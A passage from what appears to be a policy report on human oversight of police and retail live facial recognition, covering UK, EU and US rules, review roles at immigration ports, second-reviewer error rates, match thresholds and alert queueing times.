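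The court examined only the Metropolitan Police's policy, so another force with vaguer rules could still lose. The Record's report that police can now deploy the technology nationwide therefore goes a little too far. The claimants lost, but the court upheld a newer policy than the one Thompson had originally challenged. After he and Carlo first sued in May 2024, the Metropolitan Police accepted that parts of the older policy were unclear, replaced it and paid Thompson a settlement.

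### When a decision counts as automated

Data protection law already applies to every police force in the UK. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, police may process facial data to identify people only if this is strictly necessary for law enforcement. They must write an impact assessment before starting anything that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. They must also be able to demonstrate that they comply, which helps an auditor because the force has to produce the evidence.

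An impact assessment can lead a police force to hold off on using facial recognition. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that Merseyside Police have avoided deploying it because about 300,000 custody photographs were overdue for deletion. The number came to light in an assessment of handheld face checks, and a reviewer comparing two faces would not have discovered it.

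The law also restricts significant decisions that are "solely" automated. Under an amendment in force since February 2026, this means that no human is meaningfully involved. For the police, a significant decision is one with an adverse legal effect or a similarly serious adverse effect on the person. If such a decision relies on biometric data, the police may leave it to a machine only with the person's explicit consent or where the law requires or authorises this.

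If a reviewer confirms every alert within two seconds and officers then detain the people flagged, a detainee's lawyer could argue that the reviewer's involvement was not meaningful, and ask for response times and rejection rates to prove it. The argument is weaker if the officers ask their own questions before detaining anyone, or if they only speak to the person briefly and don't detain them.

In 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on a similar problem in a case about a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to give someone a contract. By analogy, an alert might count as the decision if reviewers nearly always follow it, though a court would still have to determine whether they do so for good reason or out of habit.

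Police in England and Wales must also have regard to the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice. The 2013 edition, which the Court of Appeal quoted in *Bridges*, calls for human intervention before any decision that affects someone adversely. This is the plainest official statement of the rule that a person must check each alert, but it does not specify how thorough the check must be. Breaking the code does not in itself make anyone liable, though a court may take the breach into account.

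### What the UK government proposed in November 2026

On 4 November 2026 the government responded to the consultation it had opened eleven months earlier. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) announced a statutory framework, not yet binding, for police and other public bodies, with specific powers and obligations and a single independent oversight body.

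The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes a rule under which police could use facial recognition only when they believe that wanted people could be in the area. Bridges' lawyers had asked the courts for a stricter version, requiring a reasonable suspicion or real probability that the people sought might be there, but the courts had not thought it necessary. How much the new rule would restrict police depends on its wording, because wanted people "could" be in almost any busy shopping street.

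Independent testers would also have to examine the technology for bias by age, gender and race. This would make explicit the general duty that the Court of Appeal enforced in *Bridges*, so police forces would find it harder to claim that they didn't know how to meet it.

The Home Office says that in extreme cases where a force breaks the rules, the new watchdog could take enforcement action that might end in a court injunction against using the technology. This would be slower than the power to pause deployments that the trade press reported, because a judge would have to decide, perhaps long after the deployment in question. An injunction could stop a force that persistently ignores the rules, but if a single deployment were going wrong, at a railway station for example, the commander there would still decide whether to stop it.

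In the same announcement, Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, praises the fact that a police officer takes the final decision. The Home Office doesn't say in the announcement what training, time or authority that officer should have. It may intend to leave this to the code of practice it plans to write with the new regulator.

*Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), by William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomes the plans but lists seven gaps. Webster asks which safeguards Parliament will write into the act and which will appear only in the code, how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, who will judge whether a particular use works and is acceptable, and how national standards will emerge. He also asks how the rules will be enforced against businesses, whether the new body will have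 enough resources, and what "meaningful oversight" will look like in practice. He has seen differences between forces at recent deployments, so the answers could change what some reviewers do.

Big Brother Watch objects that codes of practice "offer little legal accountability if breached". The current surveillance camera code partly supports this objection, although Parliament could give a new code stronger legal effect. The group also wants the police to stop expanding their use of facial recognition until the safeguards exist. The government has instead spent £11 million to triple the number of facial recognition vans available to forces in England and Wales. If the bill takes a year or two to become law, many more people will have passed the cameras under the existing rules.

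Replacing the existing law would also leave auditors with less to check if the new statute displaced the duties to assess risks and demonstrate compliance. The ICO's *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) says that data protection law must remain central, though the ICO, as the UK's data protection regulator, has an obvious interest in saying so.

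### The United States

An April 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget sets minimum practices for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must presume that AI is high-impact if it identifies people in public places by their biometric data. Before using such a system, they must test it and write an impact assessment. They must also train its operators, monitor its performance and provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system.

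The memorandum does not set a number of reviewers or a standard for their accuracy. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing but must report the waiver to the budget office. The rules bind only federal agencies, not the city police departments and county sheriffs that do much of the policing residents see.

A Washington State law in force since 2021 requires "meaningful human review" when a government agency uses facial recognition to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Unlike many policies that use such a phrase, the law defines it, as review by one or more people who have training and the authority to alter the decision. Police need a warrant for real-time identification, except in an emergency or when a court order allows them to look for a missing person or identify someone who has died. They can't use a match as the only grounds for probable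 cause in a criminal investigation.

The definition still describes the reviewer's position more than how well they review. A trained officer with full authority who confirms every match would seem to meet it. But it excludes a junior employee who is only allowed to pass alerts on, and it gives a defence lawyer two specific things to ask about.

### Shops and other private operators

Many of these rules don't apply to shops that watch for thieves. In Britain, the public sector equality duty doesn't cover private businesses, and courts can't normally review their policies as they reviewed the Metropolitan Police's. Businesses must still follow the general data protection rules, including those on automated decisions, and equality law forbids them to discriminate against customers. If a guard wrongly asks a customer to leave, the customer can complain to the ICO or sue, but may not know that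 software was involved.

The UK government plans a separate legal code for private operators. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, wants the code to be mandatory, according to Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute wants UK to make retail facial recognition code mandatory*. Facewatch, which supplies facial recognition to shops, welcomed the plan because it had feared a gap between the rules for police and those for business. Fraser Sampson, a former surveillance camera commissioner now on Facewatch's board, warned that having a regulator does not guarantee success.

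EU data protection law makes it difficult for private operators to use these systems, even before the AI Act's oversight duties apply. In 2021, Spain's data protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million. The company had scanned everyone who entered some of its shops in order to find people whom courts had barred from them, and careful review of the matches could not have made that scanning lawful.

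In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system alerted employees to suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the company had not tested the system's accuracy or properly trained and overseen its staff, and that employees acting on false matches had followed customers around the shop or accused them in front of others. Under a settlement, Rite Aid may not use facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Employees acted on the alerts in every one of these incidents, and the FTC treated their lack of preparation as part of the company's failure.

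Some places ban private businesses from using facial recognition. Portland, Oregon, has done so in places open to the public since 2021, and people can sue businesses that violate the ban.

### Who can make a deployer stop

The ICO currently has the strongest powers over deployers in the UK. It can demand information, inspect an organisation, order it to stop processing personal data and fine it up to £17.5 million or, for a business, 4% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. It reserves fines on public bodies for the most serious cases. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner can encourage compliance with the camera code, review how the code works and give advice, but cannot order a police force to stop using a system. Courts can declare a policy unlawful, but only if someone brings a case and pays for it.

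In the EU, national authorities enforce the AI Act. Data protection authorities generally do this for police use of facial recognition. Fines for businesses can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3% for breaches of the oversight duties. Each country decides whether and how much its public authorities can be fined.

The table lists the main rules. "No number set" means the law requires or assumes human review but does not specify how many people must do it.

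| Jurisdiction and status | Who must review | How many people | With what authority | Recorded where | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, live identification by police: in force | A court or independent authority, before use | One authority for each use; no number set for alerts | To refuse or end the use | Application for approval; EU database | National AI and data protection authorities |
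| EU, high-risk identification systems: from 2 December 2027 | Trained people chosen by the deployer | Two for each identification, unless the law exempts police or border authorities | To override results and halt the system | System logs, kept for at least six months | National AI authorities |
| England and Wales, police: in force | A reviewer for each alert; a senior officer before deployment, under force policy | No number set | To reject an alert; to refuse or end a deployment | Impact assessment; the force's log of alerts | ICO and courts |
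| England and Wales, police: proposed | Not yet specified | Not yet specified | Not yet specified | Not yet specified | New oversight body, through a court injunction |
| UK, private operators: in force | Someone meaningfully involved, unless the law permits an automated decision | No number set | Enough to influence the decision | Impact assessment | ICO and courts |
| US federal agencies: in force | Trained operators | No number set | To intervene | AI impact assessment | The agency itself, reporting to the budget office |
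| Washington State agencies: in force | Trained reviewers | One or more | To alter the decision | Public accountability report | Courts |
| Portland, Oregon, private businesses: in force | Nobody, because the city bans the use | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | People who sue |

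## Who should hold each oversight role

Most of these laws let the deployer decide who does which job. A detailed public example comes from Immigration Enforcement, the part of the Home Office that finds and removes people who have no right to be in the UK. It uses live facial recognition at ports to look for people who return in breach of a deportation order or are wanted for immigration-related crimes. It announced a trial at Holyhead, a ferry port in Wales, for the week of 23 February 2026.

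The Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026) assign the roles in the table. Version 2.0, published on 24 February 2026, kept the roles from the first version (2025) but widened the watchlist, which had covered only people under deportation orders.

Like the police, Immigration Enforcement calls its commanders gold, silver and bronze. Gold sets the strategy for a deployment, silver runs it, and bronze directs staff on the ground.

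| Role | Decision it owns | Who holds it at the ports | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorising officer | Whether, where and when to deploy, and with which watchlist | A fairly senior civil servant (Grade 7) | A director, who can veto the deployment |
| Silver commander | Whether to continue, suspend or end the deployment | An official who may be one grade lower | Gold commander |
| Reviewer | Whether the two faces match | A police officer, then an immigration officer | Silver commander, for concerns about the system |
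| Engagement officer | Whether to approach, and what to do next | An immigration officer | Bronze commander |
| System engineer | How to set up the cameras and software | Engineers on loan from a police force | The police force that lends them |
| Outside body | Whether the deployer follows the rules | The ICO and the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner | Nobody in the deployer's organisation |

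### Authorising a deployment

The authorising officer has to explain in writing why the deployment is necessary, not just desirable, and why no less intrusive method would work. They need reasonable grounds to suspect that at least one person on the watchlist will pass the cameras, and they must confirm that the threshold will be above 0.64. The officer therefore needs to know enough law to apply these tests and enough statistics to question a supplier's error rate. Each approval covers at most three days, so somebody has to make the case again for a longer operation.

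In both Immigration Enforcement and British Transport Police, the gold commander may also be the authorising officer, so the same person can plan an operation and judge whether it is justified. A gold commander who has spent three weeks arranging staff and equipment is unlikely to conclude that officers could have found the same people without cameras.

Under the College of Policing's guidance, as it stood in May 2024, forces should separate three jobs: overseeing the force's use of facial recognition as a whole, authorising a deployment, and commanding it on the ground. Immigration Enforcement isn't a police force, but it tells staff to have regard to this guidance. Letting the gold commander authorise a deployment doesn't necessarily breach this separation, because gold commands a single operation and silver runs it. Immigration Enforcement departs more clearly from the guidance by also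 requiring the official responsible for the whole programme to authorise each deployment. This adds someone who can refuse, but that official may later be reluctant to criticise a deployment they approved. Auditors should compare duties rather than titles, since in the College's example "silver" is the authorising officer.

In an urgent case, such as an imminent threat to life, British Transport Police allow an inspector to authorise a deployment. A superintendent must then decide whether it continues. The silver commander, who decides whether to switch the cameras off, may also be an inspector, so the force should make sure that the inspector who authorised the deployment doesn't hold that role too.

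### The power to suspend

In Immigration Enforcement, the silver commander has "absolute authority to suspend or terminate the Deployment". The agency's policy for the same deployments lists possible reasons for doing so, including crowds blocking the cameras, bad weather and poor light (Immigration Enforcement, 2026). The commander also has to be satisfied that there are enough officers to respond to alerts, and reviews the deployment every two hours.

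A system that produces five false alerts every ten minutes would produce 60 in the two hours between reviews. Silver can act sooner, but only if somebody notices the problem and reports it. Under the Home Office procedure, the reviewer must report any concerns about the system's performance directly to silver. At British Transport Police, the reviewer tells the bronze commander, who passes the concern on if necessary. This spares silver some trivial complaints, but a bronze commander who wrongly dismisses a concern as trivial can keep it from reaching silver.

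It would be safer to let the reviewer pause the system at once and leave the silver commander to decide when to resume. An unnecessary pause might allow a wanted person to walk past, but it would usually last only a few minutes.

Silver needs to know how the system normally performs and needs enough standing to end the operation. Silver reports to gold, who may be more senior and may have approved the deployment, and someone who expects to suffer for ending a superior's operation is unlikely to do it. Silver also shouldn't review alerts, because a person busy comparing two faces may not notice that the last six alerts all came from the same camera.

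After the deployment, silver must ensure that someone evaluates it, including how well the safeguards worked. The record then goes to the authorising officer. If that officer was also gold, the people who ran the operation are assessing their own work. Somebody outside the command team should check the evaluation. Immigration Enforcement's internal oversight body, the Emerging Technology Team, could do this, but it presumably exists to introduce new technology, so it may be lenient.

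### Reviewing an alert and approaching a person

The Home Office deliberately separates the reviewer's judgement of a match from the engagement officer's decision to approach. A reviewer may support an approach, but the engagement officer always has the final say and must be satisfied that there is a match. Engagement officers therefore need to understand how the system performs, what can distort a result, and the legal basis for their actions. An officer who stops a passenger only because a colleague said so may be unable to justify the stop.

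At the ports, police currently operate the equipment. A police officer reviews each alert and, if the faces seem to match, refers it to an immigration officer for a second review. If the immigration officer agrees, they send a description of the passenger to a colleague, who approaches the passenger and establishes their identity, nationality and immigration status.

The last step is weaker than it looks because the Home Office mentions only a description. A description such as "man in his forties, green coat" helps the officer find the right passenger, but not judge whether he is the man on the watchlist. Sending both pictures to the officer's phone would let them make the separate decision the procedure requires.

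Immigration Enforcement's policy contradicts the procedure by leaving the operator, meaning the reviewer, with "full control" and the decision on whether to act. British Transport Police and Dorset Police's *Overt Deployment of Live Facial Recognition* (2026) uses almost the same sentence, but with "officer" instead of "operator", so this may be a drafting slip. Even so, after a wrongful stop, the reviewer and the engagement officer could each produce an official document that makes the other responsible.

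British Transport Police's policy (version 2.5, February 2026) does not make clear whether two people must handle each alert. In one part, the system shows the pictures to the operator "or" the engagement officer, and whoever reviews them decides whether to approach the person. In another, the engagement officer reviews the alert and makes the final decision, possibly with the operator's input. The operator's job description suggests that the force expects both to take part, but the policy would still allow one officer to review an alert and stop the person without a colleague seeing the pictures.

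Where staffing allows, it is better for one person to confirm a match and another to approach the man it identifies. An officer who does both approaches him expecting him to be the wanted person, and no colleague has had a chance to disagree. Combining the roles does save the time it takes to pass an alert to a colleague, and an officer who can compare the watchlist picture with the man himself has better information than anyone at a screen. A shop with a single guard could keep the roles separate by using a reviewer at head office.

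### What a second reviewer adds

The EU's two-person rule, which doesn't always bind the police, requires separate confirmations. Some invented figures show why they need to be separate.

Suppose a reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false alerts. If a second, equally good reviewer judges the same pictures independently and officers act only when both agree, the pair wrongly confirm 10% of 10%, or 1%. If the second reviewer instead sees the first one's verdict and follows it 80% of the time when it is wrong, the pair wrongly confirm 80% of 10%, or 8%, which is only slightly better than one reviewer working alone.

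The arrangement at the ports resembles the 8% case, although nobody has published the ports' error rate. The immigration officer receives only alerts that the police officer has already confirmed, and so knows the verdict before looking at the pictures. To make the checks more independent, the software could send every alert to both reviewers at once and hide each one's answer from the other until both have replied. This would also be faster, since neither would have to wait for the other.

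Even then, 1% is probably too low, because both reviewers can make the same mistake about the same picture. If five in every 100 false alerts involve people so alike that anyone would confirm the match, the pair will wrongly confirm at least 5% of false alerts, even if the software hides each reviewer's answer from the other.

A second reviewer also rejects some correct matches. If each reviewer accepts 90% of true matches, requiring both to agree keeps 81%. Whether a second reviewer is worthwhile depends largely on how often the system is right. The table assumes 1,000 alerts and two independent reviewers with these error rates.

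| Share of alerts that are correct | Wrong matches confirmed: one reviewer | Wrong matches confirmed: both required | Correct matches confirmed: one reviewer | Correct matches confirmed: both required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3 | 0.3 | 873 | 786 |
| 47% | 53 | 5 | 423 | 381 |

When 97% of alerts are correct, the second reviewer prevents about three wrongful approaches and loses 87 correct matches. When only 47% are correct, they prevent about 48 wrongful approaches and lose 42 correct matches. A deployer also has to consider how serious each error is for the people involved. Losing correct matches matters more if the watchlist contains murder suspects than if it contains petty thieves, and a wrongful approach is far worse if it leads to an arrest than if it ends with a polite question.

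A third reviewer could settle disagreements. With the same assumed error rates, the first two would disagree on 18% of alerts. If only those alerts went to a third independent reviewer, the team would confirm 97.2% of true matches and 2.8% of false alerts. Both rates are better than a single reviewer's, but many deployments won't have a third trained person available, and the flagged person may leave before the team decides.

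### Police, civilian or vendor staff

Reviewers don't need police powers, because they don't stop anyone. Police officers know what may happen to a person after a match, and may find it easier to contradict colleagues of the same rank. Civilian staff can stay in the job for years and become good at it, and using them frees more officers for street duty. Civilians may hesitate to tell a sergeant that he is about to stop the wrong man, so their manager should make clear that they are expected to speak up. Either group can do the job if the deployer trains them and supports them when they reject an alert.

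Vendor staff shouldn't decide whether alerts are correct, because their employer has an interest in making the software look accurate. Many alerts count as true on the reviewer's word alone, so vendor staff would in effect be producing the performance figures for their own product. They can still advise on faults, since they may know the software's weaknesses best.

Dorset Police's policy, which took effect on 16 July 2026, may unintentionally allow volunteers and contractors to review alerts. It lets trained "officers and staff" do so, and defines that phrase to include both groups. The force may not use contractors as reviewers, but somebody should ask whether it does.

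Suppliers can also influence reviewers through training. Operators at British Transport Police must take a course run by the supplier and be signed off as competent before they use the live system. The supplier is well placed to teach people how to operate its product but less likely to dwell on when it fails, so the deployer should teach that part itself, using examples from its own cameras.

The College of Policing wants training to cover how to respond to an alert, what the technology can do, how it affects people, and the relevant human rights, data protection and equality law. Immigration Enforcement also wants operators to understand how an inappropriate response can cause injustice. Neither specifically mentions practice in comparing unfamiliar faces, which is most of a reviewer's job. A deployer could add this practice cheaply, using pairs of similar faces where the trainer knows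 whether both show the same person.

### On site or remote

A reviewer on site can see the scene and talk directly to officers and the commander. But an excited team waiting for an arrest may pressure a reviewer in the same van to confirm an alert.

Remote review becomes more attractive as fixed cameras spread. The Metropolitan Police plan more of them in the West End and Soho, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. A remote team can cover several quiet sites, which gives each reviewer more practice, and it can more easily include two people who work independently. But a failed radio link could leave a reviewer unable to stop officers from approaching the wrong person.

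Remote review seems acceptable if officers wait for the reviewer's answer and treat a lost connection as a rejection. A commander should still be at the site. The Home Office requires bronze commanders to be present unless the silver commander directs otherwise. It has no such rule for the silver commander, who has the power to suspend the deployment. If the silver commander is elsewhere, the bronze commander should be able to suspend it too.

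### Selected or ordinary reviewers

Mike Neville, a former Metropolitan Police detective, founded the force's unit of "super-recognisers", officers with an exceptional memory for faces. He thinks the force now spends too much on technology and too little on staff. The New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) reports that his freedom of information request showed the force identified 10,431 of the 17,760 images of unknown suspects it received in the year to March 2025. People made 80% of those identifications, and software made the other 2,126.

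These figures show that people still identify many suspects, but not that people are more accurate than software. To establish that, we would need to know how many images each attempted and how often each was wrong. The figures also concern recorded images rather than live alerts. Neville's officers search earlier arrest photographs for a face they may remember, whereas a reviewer of live alerts has both pictures on the screen and needs to be good at comparing them.

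Selecting reviewers for this skill is worth trying if experiments show that people differ reliably in it. A reviewer who wrongly confirms only 5% of false alerts would make fewer such errors alone than the pair in the 8% example. But a small force may have too few highly skilled people to cover every shift, and colleagues may stop questioning someone officially recognised as good with faces. Using a short matching test to exclude the weakest candidates would avoid most of these problems and still leave enough people to fill a rota.

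### The system engineer

System engineers set up the cameras and adjust the software, so they need more technical training than anyone else on the team. At British Transport Police, they record the system's calibration before each deployment, at regular intervals during it and whenever they change something. An auditor can use these records to check whether a burst of false alerts followed an adjustment.

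Immigration Enforcement borrows its engineers from a police force, which manages them. Immigration Enforcement says these engineers also follow their own force's policy. If silver asks for a change that the lending force doesn't allow, the engineer has conflicting duties to the two organisations. They should agree beforehand who decides, and silver must be able to have the system switched off even if the lending force objects. Dorset Police avoid some of this confusion by keeping responsibility for the system's performance and for fixing faults, even when other forces help with a deployment.

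A person who did both the engineer's and the reviewer's jobs could change how many alerts appear and then judge them. An overworked reviewer could raise the threshold to reduce the number of alerts, and nobody would notice the wanted people the system then missed. The Home Office already allows some overlap, because operators may have to adjust the threshold for a particular watchlist picture during a deployment. The commander should approve each change, and the log should show who made it and why.

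### Approval inside the organisation or by someone outside

The Home Office's *Options assessment* lists seven outside bodies that oversee parts of police facial recognition in Britain, including the ICO, the police inspectorate and the Forensic Science Regulator, and calls the arrangement a "patchwork". Police do not need approval from any of them before an ordinary deployment.

In February 2026, the civil liberties group Liberty asked for independent authorisation modelled on the EU's AI Act. Liberty and 11 other groups later called for a judge or an independent administrative authority to approve each live deployment, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society*. Police would have to submit a human rights impact assessment and show that they had exhausted other ways of finding the person.

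Immigration Enforcement shows why it might help to have an outsider authorise deployments. Its authorising officers work for the department that writes the rules and wants the results. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the department added people wanted on charges or warrants to the permitted watchlist, and officials of the same grade kept approving deployments. The government now plans to use live facial recognition for "general immigration enforcement", including to locate undocumented people, according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*. An official who thought a deployment went too far would have to tell their own employer. A judge could more easily refuse a poorly justified deployment, but couldn't block an expansion that Parliament had authorised.

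Any such requirement would have to cover more than the police. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wants the new framework to cover all public bodies that enforce the law, such as local councils and the tax authority.

Supporters of internal approval can argue that a senior officer knows the area and the intelligence, can decide quickly, and has to answer for the result. A judge would probably hear only the police's side and might approve almost everything. Delay is a weaker objection to judicial approval, because the law could let police start in an emergency and seek approval afterwards, as the EU does. The workload may also be manageable, since the Western Australian trial involved about five deployments a week, though London would need more capacity.

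Gikay (2026), of Brunel University, proposes keeping internal approval and adding independent approval for specified deployments that need closer scrutiny. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, similarly wants an independent regulator to authorise high-risk uses in advance, according to Biometric Update's *Set and enforce clear lines for police biometrics, UK Commissioner tells policymakers*. He also wants the regulator to audit and inspect deployments. It would need staff who can examine logs and test software, which makes his question about the planned body's resources more pressing. It would also be inspecting deployments it had approved. Leaving approval to a court would avoid this problem, and having separate teams for approval and inspection within the regulator would reduce it.

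A tiered approval system seems best. A court could approve deployments at protests or near clinics, permanent cameras, and any new category of people on a watchlist. A senior officer outside the command team could approve the rest, and the regulator could inspect a sample. The law should list the deployments that need a court's approval, because a force that wrote its own list could avoid scrutiny by classifying a controversial deployment as routine.

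## Setting thresholds, staffing and review time

Whoever approves a deployment also decides roughly how many alerts its reviewers will face, because that number depends on the crowd, the watchlist and the threshold. Too many alerts leave reviewers no time to compare the faces. If most alerts are false, even a careful reviewer will confirm some of them by mistake, and officers will stop the wrong people. A deployer can estimate both the number of alerts and the share that will be false before switching the cameras on.

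### How many alerts to expect

Suppose 50,000 people pass a station's cameras in a day, ten of them are on the watchlist, and the system correctly flags nine of those ten. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of passers-by, it will raise about 50 false alerts, and only nine of the 59 alerts, or 15%, will be correct. If it wrongly flags 0.001%, it will raise about one false alert every two days, and about 95% of alerts will be correct.

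Crowds of this size are realistic. At the Perth Royal Show, the Western Australia Police Force scanned 223,749 faces in three deployments, an average of about 75,000 per deployment.

Tests of British police software produced rates between these two. In 2022 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, sent volunteers through the crowds at five deployments in London and Cardiff. Immigration Enforcement's *Live Facial Recognition Policy Document* (2026) reports that the system recognised 89% of watchlisted volunteers at a threshold of 0.60. At this threshold, it wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 pictures, and one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. The table applies these rates to the station.

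| False alert rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 9 | 15% |
| 0.017% (NPL test, 10,000 pictures) | 8.5 | 9 | 51% |
| 0.002% (NPL test, 1,000 pictures) | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| 0.001% | 0.5 | 9 | 95% |

The table makes the short watchlist look better than it should, because it assumes that the same ten passers-by are on both lists. If police cut a list from 10,000 pictures to 1,000 at random, probably only one of the ten would still be on it. The system would then raise about one true and one false alert a day, and precision would again be about half. Reviewers would have far less work, but an alert would be no more likely to be correct. To improve precision, police have to remove the people least likely to pass this camera.

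### The Home Office ceiling and the 0.64 threshold

Immigration Enforcement wants its systems to raise no more than one false alert per 1,000 passers-by. The official responsible for the programme endorsed this limit, which matches the College of Policing's. At the station in the example, a system could meet it with 50 of its 59 alerts wrong. The limit can help identify a badly faulty system, but it doesn't ensure that most alerts are correct.

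The ceiling also allows more false alerts as crowds grow. During a trial at the port of Holyhead in November 2025, cameras scanned about 7,500 faces, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*, so the ceiling would have allowed seven false alerts. Biometric Update's *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* reports that the Home Office has since extended its policy beyond ports to transport hubs, travel routes and events, while keeping the same ceiling. At a station with 50,000 passers-by a day, it would allow 50 false alerts a day.

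The threshold of 0.64 is a much stricter safeguard than the ceiling. NPL found no false alerts at 0.64 or above. The Holyhead trial also used 0.64 and had no false alerts, but 7,500 faces are too few to prove much. Even if the true false-alert rate were one in 2,500, a trial of that size would have about a 5% chance of producing none.

### Western Australia's errors against the ceiling

Police in Western Australia stayed far below the Home Office ceiling of one false alert per 1,000 faces. In the first three months of their 2026 trial, they scanned 905,117 faces and received 209 alerts, of which eight were incorrect, according to Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*. The incorrect alerts made up 0.0009% of scans and 3.8% of alerts. The ceiling would have allowed about 905 false alerts. If there had been that many alongside the same 201 correct ones,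 only 18% of alerts would have been correct, instead of 96%.

One reviewer could probably still have handled the workload, because 1,106 alerts over 77 deployments is about 14 per deployment. The harm would have been to the public. If officers had approached all 905 people, as they did after the trial's actual false alerts, they would have questioned about 12 innocent people per deployment.

The Eurasia Review opinion piece *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* argues that police should report false alerts both as a share of scans and as a share of alerts. For deciding staffing levels, the share of alerts is more useful when combined with the number of alerts expected per hour.

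The trial's error rate seems to have fallen over time. Two of the first 33 alerts were incorrect, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*, but only one of the 83 alerts after the first three months was. With so few errors, this could easily be chance. A change in the threshold could also explain it, but Western Australia Police Force describes its threshold only as "conservative" and gives no number. In its *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026), the force promises a setting consistent with NPL's recommendations, which suggests a threshold close to 0.64.

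### What a higher threshold costs

Immigration Enforcement gives a recognition rate of 89% at a threshold of 0.60 but no rate at 0.64, the threshold it uses. The public therefore can't tell how many more wanted people its system misses at the higher threshold.

Suppose a higher threshold cuts the false alert rate at the station from 0.017% to 0.001% but lowers the recognition rate from 90% to 80%. The station avoids eight false alerts a day and misses one more wanted person. That is probably a good trade if the watchlist consists of shoplifters, but a bad one if the missed person is planning an attack.

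Suppliers recognise this too. In Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers*, Rob Watts, president of the facial recognition company Corsight AI, contrasts the Mall of America with police pursuing an armed murderer. The mall has 40 million visitors a year and wants alerts only for near-certain matches, while the police would want to look at weaker matches too. At a false alert rate of 0.1%, the mall's guards would face about 110 false alerts a day.

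A single threshold for the whole watchlist applies the same compromise to a murder suspect and a missing child. Lowering the threshold for one urgent picture is safer than lowering it for everyone, because the extra false alerts would involve only people who resemble the person pictured. This may matter most for young people, since NPL found that the system recognised people under 20 less reliably, which it attributed partly to their age and partly to their height in a crowd.

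Better pictures can reduce both false alerts and missed matches. Immigration Enforcement recommends recent passport-style photographs for the watchlist, cameras mounted lower than ordinary CCTV, even lighting, and an "attractor" that draws people's gaze towards the lens. A typical camera can cover only three or four people side by side. If engineers set the software to process too many faces at once, it may respond late or skip parts of the video and so miss people, whatever the threshold.

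### Who may change the threshold

London's Metropolitan Police have used a facial recognition threshold of 0.64 since July 2024, and accepted 0.60 before that, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. South Wales Police also use 0.64, and an officer who wants a lower threshold must include "a full rationale" in the application to deploy. Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, pointed out in 2024 that police can lower the threshold without a judge's involvement.

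Judges have no special skill in choosing a similarity threshold, but whoever authorises a deployment, whether a judge or a senior officer, can ask how many false alerts and missed matches the force expects at the proposed threshold and at a stricter one. If the force can't answer, it isn't ready to lower the threshold.

A law that required a threshold of 0.64 everywhere wouldn't work, because different products calculate their scores differently. Essex Police have used 55 with Corsight's software, and nobody can tell from the two numbers which force is stricter. Even with the same product, a software update may change how alike two faces must be to score 0.64. A legal limit on errors would apply more consistently across products, as long as someone tested each one.

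A very low number of errors doesn't show whether a system is fair. Essex Police reported one false alert in 383,356 scans. The force later commissioned two studies of possible bias, which reached different conclusions. It paused its deployments while it worked with Corsight on the software and revised its own procedures.

### When alerts have to wait

With a false alert rate of 0.1%, the station in the example produces 59 alerts a day, or about six an hour if the cameras run for ten hours. One reviewer can handle that. If the same reviewer covered five such stations from a control room, they would receive about 30 alerts an hour. At 90 seconds per alert, reviewing them would take 45 minutes of every hour.

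This sounds comfortable, but alerts don't arrive neatly every two minutes. Several may come at once, and then all but one have to wait. Engineers estimate such waits with a standard model called M/M/1. The two Ms mean that both the gaps between alerts and the review times vary randomly, following a particular pattern in which short ones are common and long ones rare. The 1 stands for a single reviewer. The average wait is the review time multiplied by the share of time the reviewer is busy, divided by the share of time the reviewer is free:

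90 seconds × 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 270 seconds

Only one alert in four gets the reviewer's attention immediately. During a wait of about four and a half minutes, a person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers about 380 metres. The review takes another 90 seconds on average, so the person may be half a kilometre away when the officers get an answer.

The model is only a guide. If every review took exactly 90 seconds, the average wait would halve to 135 seconds, but trains and ferries deliver people in bursts, which makes waits longer. In one 11-minute deployment at Holyhead, the cameras detected 450 faces, according to the Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026).

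A deployer can use the model to compare ways of shortening the wait. The row for two reviewers assumes that each alert goes to whichever of them is free.

| Arrangement | Share of time each reviewer is busy | Average wait | Distance walked while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 alerts an hour, one reviewer | 75% | 270 seconds | 380 metres |
| 36 alerts an hour, one reviewer | 90% | 810 seconds | 1,130 metres |
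| 15 alerts an hour, one reviewer | 38% | 54 seconds | 76 metres |
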